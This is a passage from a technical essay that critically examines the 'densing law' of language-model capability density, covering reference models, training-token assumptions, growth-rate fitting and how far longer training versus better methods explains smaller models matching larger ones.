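To address this worry, Xiao and colleagues fitted the sigmoid using only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, then used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions. They judge the predictions to be good and plot them against the curve.

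This check is useful evidence for step two, but its predictions start from the larger models' measured losses. It therefore doesn't show that step one can predict those losses from size and training tokens, and step one requires the longest extrapolation. A stronger test would predict the larger models' scores from size and training tokens alone.

Other researchers have had mixed results predicting scores from loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared two-step predictions, from training compute to loss and then from loss to score, with a formula that predicts score directly from compute. They found that the two-step method compounds the errors of each step and that the direct formula extrapolates better. Across twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's predictions for models with up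 to 6.7 times more compute were off by an average of 2 points, though they were off by 5.6 points on GSM8K.

However, the direct formula wouldn't have worked with the six small models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. It is a better method for a laboratory that can afford to train larger reference models.

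*Hinted Scaling Laws* offers a method that needs less compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues make a test easier by adding part of a worked solution to the prompt, or by letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token, so even weak models score above zero. They fit one curve relating score to model scale and amount of help, then use it to predict scores without help. On the Delphi series, the prediction came within 3 points of the largest model's score, using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. Across several model families and benchmarks, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Nobody appears to have used it to measure density yet, but it would suit that purpose.

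It is hard to tell whether the extrapolation is too high or too low. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports that predicting a 70-billion-parameter model's scores through its loss underestimated how high they would go on MATH and MMLU-Pro. If f is too low for large reference models, the effective sizes of strong models come out too high.

The formula in step one probably errs in the other direction. It has no constant term, so the predicted loss approaches zero as models and training sets grow. The true loss should level off above zero, because GPT-4o could have worded each explanation in many ways. Without that floor, the formula underestimates the loss of large reference models, which makes the effective sizes of strong models too low. In the worked example, raising only the loss that remains at unlimited size, from 0.20 to 0.25, raises the effective size from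 9.6 billion to 24.6 billion parameters.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task scores from pretraining loss. They found that the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. A good fit on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on the next, although the review isn't a direct test of the densing law, which uses a sigmoid and measures loss on the benchmark answers themselves.

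### A yardstick from the authors' own model family

Sturgeon and Chan call the densing law result "suspicious", in part because it rests on "tiny in-house models". The reference models do come from the same family as MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the two densest models that Xiao and colleagues single out.

This doesn't obviously favor the authors' models. Reference models trained on better data are harder to beat, so they lower every model's density, and a model trained the same way should have a density of about 1. Yet MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, even though it shares its training text with the six small reference models. It may have trained on more than 1 trillion tokens or with a better recipe, or the extended curve may be wrong at that size. Its density alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

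The reference models' training data can also favor some kinds of model over others. Reference models trained on a lot of code would do well on HumanEval for their size, which would lower every other model's measured density on programming without affecting its density on general knowledge. If newer models then improve mainly at programming, the measured growth in density depends on how programming scores are converted into parameter counts. *Information Capacity* criticizes the use of reference models whose architecture and data differ from those of the models being measured, especially mixture-of-experts models. It also objects that the densing law paper reports only the maximum density and gives no separate results for its five benchmarks, so readers can't check how much the results differ between benchmarks.

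Xiao and colleagues call their measure "relative" density because they know of no way to measure a model's abilities absolutely. They acknowledge in a first-page footnote that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models, but in the main text they mention only "slight variations" from using different benchmarks. They don't test a second family of reference models, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the growth rate varies.

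### The choice of 1 trillion training tokens

Xiao and colleagues describe D₀ = 1 trillion tokens as a default and don't explain the choice. It is close to the 1.4 trillion tokens they list for the first LLaMA, so it suits the early models in their series. Later models were trained on far more text, and the method counts the benefit of that text as higher density.

The densities depend heavily on D₀. With the invented coefficients, the 4-billion-parameter model that scores 65% has a density of 2.4 if the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, but only 0.63 if they train on 10 trillion, so it goes from using parameters more efficiently than the reference models to using them less efficiently.

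The growth rate changes as well, because D₀ has a larger effect on high scores than on low ones. Take two models of the same size, released 18 months apart, that score 65% and 80%:

| D₀ | Effective size at 65% | Effective size at 80% | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion tokens | 9.6 billion | 218 billion | 4.0 months |
| 10 trillion tokens | 2.5 billion | 14.5 billion | 7.1 months |

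The invented coefficients affect the exact figures, but whatever their values, a larger D₀ lowers the loss that remains at unlimited size. This moves high scores away from the point where the effective size becomes infinite. Anyone who publishes a density trend should therefore calculate it for at least two values of D₀.

Fixing D₀ also means using the formula outside the range of its data. The six small models were trained on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. At 1 trillion tokens, only reference models with about 17 to 100 billion parameters fall in that range, while a 4-billion-parameter model would get 250 tokens per parameter. This may be a smaller problem than the extrapolation in model size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula of the same shape directly to benchmark scores, and its average error on held-out runs, including some with 160 tokens per parameter, was 1.8 points.

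### Rating models by how well they compress text

*Information Capacity* avoids both benchmarks and reference models. It rates 56 open models by how well they compress text, on the grounds that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A model that gives high probability to the next token needs few bits to record which token came next. The measure is:

**information capacity = (C − NLL + b) / log₂ F**

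C is the average size of a token's text in bits, and NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the average number of bits the model needs to encode a token. F is the number of arithmetic operations per token, and b is a fixed offset for each collection of text. For the paper's mixed text, the published figures fit b = −24. Qwen3-8B has 33.80 bits of text per token, needs 2.868 bits to encode each token and uses about 15.4 billion operations per token (log₂ F = 33.85). Its information capacity is therefore (33.80 − 2.868 − 24) / 33.85, or 0.205.

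Using operations instead of parameters suits mixture-of-experts models. Two of them, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, lead the ranking on mixed text with 0.242 and 0.240. The measure is also fairly steady within a family, falling only from 0.207 for Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter version to 0.203 for its 14-billion one. This lets researchers estimate a large model's loss from that of a single small one. For the Qwen2.5 family, such estimates were within 8% of the true values, whereas a power law with Kaplan's exponent was sometimes off by more than 25%.

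The measure's weakness is that it depends heavily on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Across several collections of text, *Information Capacity* finds a correlation above 0.98 between a model's rating and its average amount of text per token. For example, Llama-3.1-8B needs 2.822 bits per token, slightly fewer than Qwen3-8B, but its rating of 0.178 is well below Qwen3-8B's because its tokens contain less text, 32.84 bits on average. The two models compress text almost equally well, to 8.6% and 8.5% of its original size, so nearly all of the gap in their ratings comes from how the formula treats the tokenizer.

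The rating depends on the choice of text as much as density depends on the choice of benchmark. The Llama 3 family ranks third of eleven on English PDF documents and last on Chinese web pages. Further training after pretraining also lowers the rating, even when it makes a model more useful. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B rates 0.176 in its base version and 0.160 in its instruction-tuned version. Like the densing law, the measure therefore works best on base models, which some developers don't release.

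Information capacity also doesn't produce an effective parameter size, so it can't provide a halving time directly. It could still be used to check the densing law. If the densest models by benchmark score were no better than older models of the same size at compressing unfamiliar text, some of their apparent density would probably come from training aimed at the benchmarks.

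## Fitting a growth rate to the densest models

To turn densities into a rate, Xiao and colleagues plot each model's density against its release date and take the running maximum, the highest density any model had reached by each date. They then fit a straight line to its logarithm:

**ln ρ_max = At + B**

Here ρ_max is the running maximum, t is the number of days since Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and B is the height of the line on that day. A is the growth rate per day, so the doubling time is ln 2 / A. If A is 0.007, the highest density grows by 0.7% a day and doubles every 99 days.

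Only models that set a density record affect this line. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open models in the sample, but smaller models were already denser, so the line would be the same without it.

### The 2024 and 2025 versions

The December 2024 preprint covers 29 open base models from families including Llama, Falcon, Phi, Mistral and MiniCPM. It measures density on five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, BIG-Bench Hard and MBPP (short Python problems). Density rises from below 0.1 for LLaMA to about 3 for Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) and MiniCPM-3-4B (September 2024).

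The preprint gives two sets of numbers for the fit. Its opening summary gives an A of about 0.007, a doubling time of 99 days, and an R² of about 0.93, where R² is the share of the variation in ln ρ_max that the line accounts for. The main text gives an A of 0.0073, a doubling time of 95 days, and an R² of 0.912. Rounding could explain the difference in A but not the difference in R², so the numbers probably come from two slightly different fits. The growth rates are similar, at 13-fold a year for the first and 14-fold for the second.

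A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University, it covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025, and the doubling time is 3.5 months, or about 107 days. The university describes the same basic method and says it assumes that models of different sizes have equal density if developers build them the same way and train them fully. But models often aren't trained fully. Xiao and colleagues say that developers of extremely large models usually lack the compute and data to train them optimally, and they attribute Llama 3.1 405B's lower density to this.

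Adding 22 models and about seven months of releases therefore changed the doubling time only slightly, which supports the law, but growth could still have slowed in the later months. At 99 days per doubling, density would have doubled 5.6 times between LLaMA and MiniCPM-3-4B. At 107 days, it would have doubled 7.5 times by the end of April 2025. The difference is fewer than two doublings in the last eight months, or one every 4.3 months. This calculation is rough because neither fitted line has to pass through its end points, and the added models may have changed the early part of the series.

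With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the fitted line would rise from a density of just under 0.1 to about 17 by April 2025. A 4-billion-parameter model would then match a reference model with nearly 70 billion parameters. If the benchmarks are the same five, the scores behind densities this high are probably close to the ceiling, where small differences in score change effective size the most.

### How much one model can change the rate

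Here is a small example with invented densities for eight models.

| Release (days from start) | Density | Running maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 120 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 220 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 260 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 340 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 430 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 560 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Five of the eight models set a record. Write y for ln ρ_max, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages of t and y over the five records. The slope of the best-fitting line is:

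**A = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²**

This gives A = 0.0065, a doubling time of 107 days and an R² of 0.93, close to the published results. The next table shows how the results change when one of the record-setting models is left out.

| Model left out | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 107 days | 10.6-fold |
| Day 0 | 139 days | 6.2-fold |
| Day 120 | 100 days | 12.6-fold |
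| Day 220 | 107 days | 10.8-fold |
| Day 340 | 108 days | 10.4-fold |
| Day 560 | 88 days | 17.9-fold |

The first and last models affect the fitted growth rate most because the formula weights each point by its distance from the average date. Estimated density growth is about 6-fold a year without the first model and about 18-fold without the last. R² can't be used to choose between these estimates, since it rises to 0.996 without the first model even though the doubling time becomes 30% longer.

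The result also depends on which points go into the fit. The calculation above uses one point per record and gives 107 days. Using the running maximum on all eight release dates gives 116 days, because the flat stretches then count as data. Anyone publishing a rate should say which method they used.

The growth rate of the real series depends on its first and last points in much the same way. Density rises 30-fold, from 0.1 for LLaMA to 3 for Gemma 2 9B, which is 4.9 doublings. Gemma 2 9B came out 489 days after LLaMA, so these two models alone give 100 days per doubling, almost exactly the published rate. But Xiao and colleagues give LLaMA's density only as "below 0.1". If it were 0.05, the same calculation would give 83 days.

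### Why a high R² is weak evidence

A running maximum can't fall, so a rising line will usually fit it fairly well. That makes a high R² a poor test of whether growth is exponential at a constant rate. Suppose density doubled every 2 months in the first half of a period and every 6 months in the second half, a two-thirds drop in growth rate. A single line through evenly spaced points would give a doubling time of 3 months and an R² of 0.94, which is higher than the R² of either published fit.

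We also can't tell much about the precision of the rate from R² unless we know how many points the line was fitted to. With n points, the standard error of A, as a fraction of A, is √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2)). The table applies this formula to an R² of 0.93 and a doubling time of 99 days.

| Number of records | 95% range for the doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 66 to 200 days |
| 10 | 81 to 128 days |
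| 29 | 89 to 111 days |

The last row would apply only if all 29 models had set records, which they did not. The true number is probably much closer to the first two rows.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the errors are independent. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain the problem using the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. A regression on time treats each departure from the trend as temporary, so an unusually good year has no effect on the next. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift instead:

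**y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t**

Each value is the previous one plus an average change μ and a random shock n_t. Each shock stays in the series, so errors accumulate. Farmer and Lafond tested this model on 53 technologies by repeatedly forecasting from past data alone, and found that it was on average more accurate than a regression on time, especially over short periods.

Under the random walk, the best estimate of the rate μ is the average change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. The values in between help to measure the size of the shocks but don't affect this estimate. In the invented example, this method gives a doubling time of 99 days, and the standard error of A is 0.0024, compared with 0.0010 from the regression. Forecasts from short series have a further source of error because the size of the shocks is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's formula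 for the squared forecast error includes the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. With the four changes in the example, this factor is 3.

Their data also suggest that fast progress tends to be uneven. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. If the same held for density, a doubling time of 3.5 months measured over 26 months would have a one-standard-error range of 2.3 to 7.3 months. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they covered, improved only about a third as fast as that. A running maximum is also not a true random walk, since it never falls. Still, the range gives some idea of how uncertain a growth rate fitted to 26 months of data may be.

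Running maxima in other industries also tend to rise in jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) covers about 1.74 million electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it tracks the best performance of any component put on sale up to each year. It counts a rise of at least 26% as a substantial advance, and 78% of episodes of such advances lasted only one year. On average, the first year's gain made up 79% of the three-year total. Typically only about 1.5% of products came within 25% of the best performance.

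If density behaves similarly, the fitted rate depends on whether a jump falls just before the end of the data. M'Hamdi and Jeong reduce their dependence on single products by using each year's 99th percentile instead of its maximum, and they leave out years with fewer than 40 products. A sample of 29 language models is too small for this method, but averaging the three densest models in each half-year would also reduce the dependence on single models.

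### More models, higher records

The running maximum also rises because there are more models. Suppose there were no progress, and each new model's density came from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The best of 29 models would still be, on average, about two doublings denser than the first. Most of that rise would come early, when records are easier to beat.

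Two doublings is well short of the 4.9 between LLaMA and Gemma 2 9B, so this effect could explain a good part of the trend but is unlikely to explain all of it. The extra attempts inflate estimates of how fast training methods are improving, but they don't matter to someone who just wants to run the best model available.

Taking the maximum also favors models whose scores are too high, perhaps because test questions leaked into their training data. Such a model is more likely to set a record, which stands until another model beats it, while a model whose score is too low drops out of the fit. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimize heavily for benchmarks and that many add instruction-tuning data during pretraining. Testing only base models doesn't remove the problem, and they leave a full solution to future work.

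The choice of curve needs testing too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the running maximum of scores on each of several benchmarks. It chooses among them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes extra coefficients, and warns that its samples are small. Xiao and colleagues fit only a straight line to the logarithm of density. Comparing that line with a curve that flattens over time would be a useful check, though with so few records the result might well be inconclusive.

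### Did growth speed up after ChatGPT?

Xiao and colleagues also claim that density began to grow 50% faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Using only MMLU scores, for models going back to GPT-3, they fit one line to the period before the release and another to the period after it. The slope, A, rises from 0.0048 to 0.0073, so the doubling time falls from 144 days to 95. They suggest that this happened because investment increased and more good open models lowered the cost of doing research. The later slope matches the one for all five benchmarks together, so the result for that period doesn't seem peculiar to MMLU.

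The earlier slope is much less reliable. Few models before LLaMA scored well above guessing on MMLU, and Xiao and colleagues leave that period out of their main analysis because most open models then lacked meaningful scores. The preprint's text doesn't specify which models the earlier line uses, or how many.

Suppose the earlier line went through GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla. With the invented coefficients from the worked example of converting scores to sizes, their densities on MMLU would be about 0.010, 0.021 and 0.18. (PaLM's would be about 0.03, too low to set a record.) The line through these three points has a doubling time of 6.7 months, compared with 16.8 months if Chinchilla is left out. The true coefficients would give other numbers, but the earlier rate would still depend heavily on one model, so the choice of models could easily produce a 50% speed-up.

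Chinchilla also raises a problem for the main fit. It came out in March 2022 and, with the same coefficients, was slightly denser than any of the LLaMA models. DeepMind never released its weights, so it falls outside a sample of open models. Without it, the record starts with LLaMA in February 2023, at about the density Chinchilla had reached 11 months earlier.

If the series started with Chinchilla, at the same density of 0.1, the 30-fold rise to Gemma 2 9B would have taken 27 months instead of 16, and the doubling time would be 5.5 months instead of 3.3. This is close to the 5.9 months from comparing Chinchilla with Phi-3-mini. The published rate may therefore describe open models fairly, which were catching up with closed ones in 2023, but overstate how fast the best methods, open or closed, were improving.

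Choosing the date of the break in advance is another weakness, because a line that bends at a different nearby date might fit as well or better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead searches for the date that best fits the data, using a scale that combines many benchmarks. It finds a break in April 2024, when progress on that scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is a 1.95-fold increase, just under the paper's 2-fold threshold for an acceleration. The scale measures capability without adjusting for model size, so this result doesn't contradict a speed-up in density after ChatGPT. A similar search on the density data would show whether November 2022 fits better than other dates.

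### The authors' interests and the case for their result

Five of the preprint's ten authors work at ModelBest, which makes the MiniCPM models. ModelBest builds small models for phones and other devices, so it benefits if people believe that small models are improving quickly.

However, MiniCPM-3-4B, the authors' own model, doesn't seem to exaggerate the rate. It has about the same density as Gemma 2 9B but came out ten weeks later, so the doubling time from LLaMA is 114 days to MiniCPM-3-4B and 100 days to Gemma 2 9B. Removing MiniCPM-3-4B would therefore probably make growth look slightly faster. The reference models or the choice of which models to include could still bias the estimate, and this calculation wouldn't reveal either bias.

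Sturgeon and Chan, who reran the analysis of the factual-knowledge test, are harsher about the densing law. Besides objecting to the reference models, they write that the paper fails to control for "obvious confounds" and uses several statistical tricks that inflate the significance of its result. They say this in a footnote to a post about another paper, and they don't name the tricks or estimate their effects. They do ask whether developers might be spending more compute on training small models, which would raise density without any improvement in methods.

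The weaknesses of the running maximum described above would justify some of that criticism, but they could arise without any intent to mislead. The law explicitly concerns the highest density, and a running maximum is the natural way to track a record. Xiao and colleagues report R² without claiming statistical significance. They also published the six small reference models and their architectures on a page called *DensingLaw ScalingModels*, so other researchers can check the first step of the conversion or repeat it with different training text.

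The evidence that density rose a great deal between 2023 and 2025 is stronger than the evidence for the exact rate. One mismeasured model or a growing number of releases can't easily explain a 30-fold rise in 16 months, and the paired comparisons in which both sizes are known also show density rising. The fit doesn't support a figure as precise as "3.5 months", because changing the first or last model, or counting Chinchilla, can move the doubling time by a month or two, far more than the difference between the two published versions.

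## Separating better training methods from more training

A small model can match an older, larger one because its developer found a better method or trained it for longer. Both reduce the parameter count needed, but longer training costs more and brings diminishing returns, while a better method can lower the cost for everyone who copies it. Capability density doesn't separate the two, because it compares every model with reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of its growth to larger and cleaner training sets.

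### How much extra text alone can shrink a model

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives a formula that predicts a model's loss on ordinary text from its size and its training tokens:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

It has the same form as the formula in the densing law's first step, plus a constant E, the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with N and D as plain counts. With these, we can calculate how small a model could match Chinchilla if its developer changed only the amount of training text.

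1. Calculate Chinchilla's loss. With 70 billion parameters, the size term A/N^α is 0.0835. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the text term B/D^β is 0.1632. Adding E gives a loss of 1.937.
2. Recalculate the text term for the larger training set. At 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, it falls to 0.0840.
3. Let the size term rise by the same amount. It can reach 0.0835 + 0.1632 − 0.0840 = 0.1627 without changing the loss.
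4. Convert that back to a size. (406.4 / 0.1627)^(1/0.34) is about 9.8 billion parameters.

The new model is one-seventh the size of Chinchilla and needs no new training method. Training it takes about 8.9 × 10²³ operations, 1.5 times Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³.

The result depends heavily on the coefficients. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the original coefficients to more decimal places, and using those raises the answer from 9.8 to 12 billion parameters. It also refits the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper, which gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658 (as listed in Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*). With these values the answer is 20 billion parameters, so the model is only 3.4 times smaller than Chinchilla and takes 3.1 times the training compute.

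The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of text. Each row gives the model size that matches Chinchilla's loss and the training compute as a multiple of Chinchilla's.

| Training tokens | Size, published values | Compute | Size, refitted values | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 | 70 billion | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 18 billion | 0.9 | 30 billion | 1.5 |
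| 15 trillion | 9.8 billion | 1.5 | 20 billion | 3.1 |
| 50 trillion | 6.6 billion | 3.3 | 16 billion | 8.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 billion | – | 10.7 billion | – |

The second row is a good reason to prefer the refitted values. The published values imply that DeepMind could have matched Chinchilla with a model a quarter of the size and slightly less compute, which contradicts the paper's advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The refitted values are consistent with that advice, but they are imprecise. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B.

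The formula may also be less accurate this far from its data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's advice on balancing size and text, but a 9.8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is far from that balance, with about 1,500 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) found that a formula usually extrapolates more accurately if it lets the effects of size and text interact.

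Even so, the last row of the table is useful, because it limits what longer training can explain. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and about the same MMLU score as Chinchilla. By the refitted values, no amount of Chinchilla's kind of text would bring a model that small down to Chinchilla's loss. By the published values it would take about 1,800 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as Llama 3. So something besides longer training must have helped, perhaps better text or training aimed at exam-like questions. (A model can also match another's MMLU score without matching its loss on ordinary text.)

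### How much longer developers now train

The same calculation can split the fall in size between any two models with known training sets into the part due to longer training and the part due to everything else. If a hypothetical 4-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matched Chinchilla 25 months after Chinchilla's release, the total reduction would be 17.5-fold, or 4.1 halvings, for a halving time of 6.1 months. With the published values, longer training accounts for 2.8 of those halvings, leaving 1.3 for everything else, a halving time of 19 months. With the refitted values, it accounts for 1.8 and leaves 2.4, a halving time of 11 months.

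For the field as a whole, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the ratio that the Chinchilla paper recommends. The data in Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* include these models:

| Model | Released | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
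| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 484 | 16 |

Some of the growth comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 20 times Chinchilla's if we count only active parameters, but about the same if we count all of them. The table also supports the explanation for Llama 3.1 405B's low density, since that model's ratio is less than a fifth of Llama 3 70B's.

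If developers had raised the ratio 3.1-fold a year, starting from Chinchilla's, and changed nothing else, the size needed for Chinchilla's loss would have fallen in two years from 70 billion parameters to 21 billion by the published values, or 29 billion by the refitted ones. That is a halving time of 14 or 19 months. The paired comparisons mostly gave halving times of 3 to 9 months, so longer training explains a substantial part of the fall in parameter count, but probably less than half.

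### What a fixed amount of training compute can buy

Another way to isolate methods is to hold training compute fixed and check whether scores still rise. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, over 2,000 of which they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below. This attainable score is less sensitive to one unusual result than the maximum. They counted only the compute used to pretrain the base model, but the scores also reflect any post-training.

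They fitted the curve to models from one period, then checked how many models from the next period stayed below it. The first period ran to June 2024, and the next three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. On four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MUSR, a test of reasoning about short stories), the share below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. Newer models exceeded the curve more often on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

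A tolerance of 2 points is not very strict, since the share of models above the curve could double from 2% to 4% and still count as stable. But the curves also held for most of the additional models, which run to March 2026, again with MATH as the main exception. Even on MATH, the attainable score rose mainly for models with a lot of training compute and showed little sign of rising for the others.

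The results look very different at a fixed parameter count. Zhang and colleagues estimate the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of their data:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models | Any size, 10²⁴ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The last column comes from curves fitted to all periods together. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so its expected scores are close to those in that column. On MMLU-Pro, the expected score is close to what the latest 13-billion-parameter models reach, so longer training alone could explain most of the rise from 0.15. On MATH, the latest models score far above the curve, and only better methods, better data or post-training can explain the difference.

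Contamination is another possible explanation for the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by comparing scores on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, with scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. If models had seen the AIME questions in training, models released after the competition should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This is mildly reassuring about AIME, but it can't rule out contamination of MATH, because all the models were released after MATH was.

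### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

If methods matter, it also makes a difference whether every developer has them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided up the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their model is:

**ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period + developer + remainder**

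Here y is the score and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures what one company does consistently better than others. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Shared progress between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025) had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. It would raise a score of 30% to about 46%.

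This is compatible with the stable MMLU-Pro curve that Zhang and colleagues found, though the two results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues put everything up to June 2024 into their first period, so they would miss most of the progress that Mertens and colleagues measure. Mertens and colleagues also track typical models instead of the best ones, and typical models can improve by adopting what the best developers already do.

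Differences between developers were even larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Microsoft made Phi-3-mini, the end point of many of the paired comparisons above, so those halving times partly reflect Microsoft's unusual approach. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After accounting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

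For the highest-scoring models, compute mattered far more than methods. Their training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, enough to explain the whole rise in the top score. Small models improved mainly through better methods. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold from January 2023. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to this drop.

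Including smaller developers raises that 50-fold fall to nearly 8,000-fold. Methods are unlikely to have improved that much in about two years. The threshold is also low, at roughly 24% before the correction, on a test where guessing gets about 10%. A few models trained on contaminated data or with help from a larger model could produce most of the extra fall.

On the hardest MATH problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that methods have improved most in mathematics.

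### Better text or better models?

"Methods" includes the choice of training text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separates the effect of the text from that of the rest of the training recipe. The researchers trained small models on combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of up to 3.7.

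Changing both together gave an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap somewhat. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year for algorithms alone, at fixed data and model size.

The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, almost 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla, and some methods only help in larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, and they found that much of the rest depends on scale. Developers now train small models with a lot of compute, so the true rate of improvement for such models may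 be higher than these experiments suggest.

Small models have little capacity to spare for poor material, so careful text selection probably helps them most. This could also shift the balance in favor of model design.

### Distillation and pruning

Developers can also start from a larger model. Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher.

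Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models with the models they came from. Three derive from Llama 3.1 8B (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B) and two from Gemma 2 27B (Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B). Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its parent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the other four received too little training after compression.

A compressed model can be useful even if its density is lower than its parent's. For example, if an 8-billion-parameter parent has a density of 2, it matches a 16-billion-parameter reference model. A pruned 4-billion version with a density of 1.5 matches a 6-billion reference model. The pruned model is worse than its parent, but it fits in half the memory and is better than a reference model of its own size.

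Distillation has worked better for reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, R1, and other developers have since used similar methods. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models from 2024 and earlier, so their result doesn't cover this kind of distillation. Data from Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helps more on MATH, where base models score far below the attainable limit, than on MMLU-Pro, where they already score close to it and post-training has little to add.

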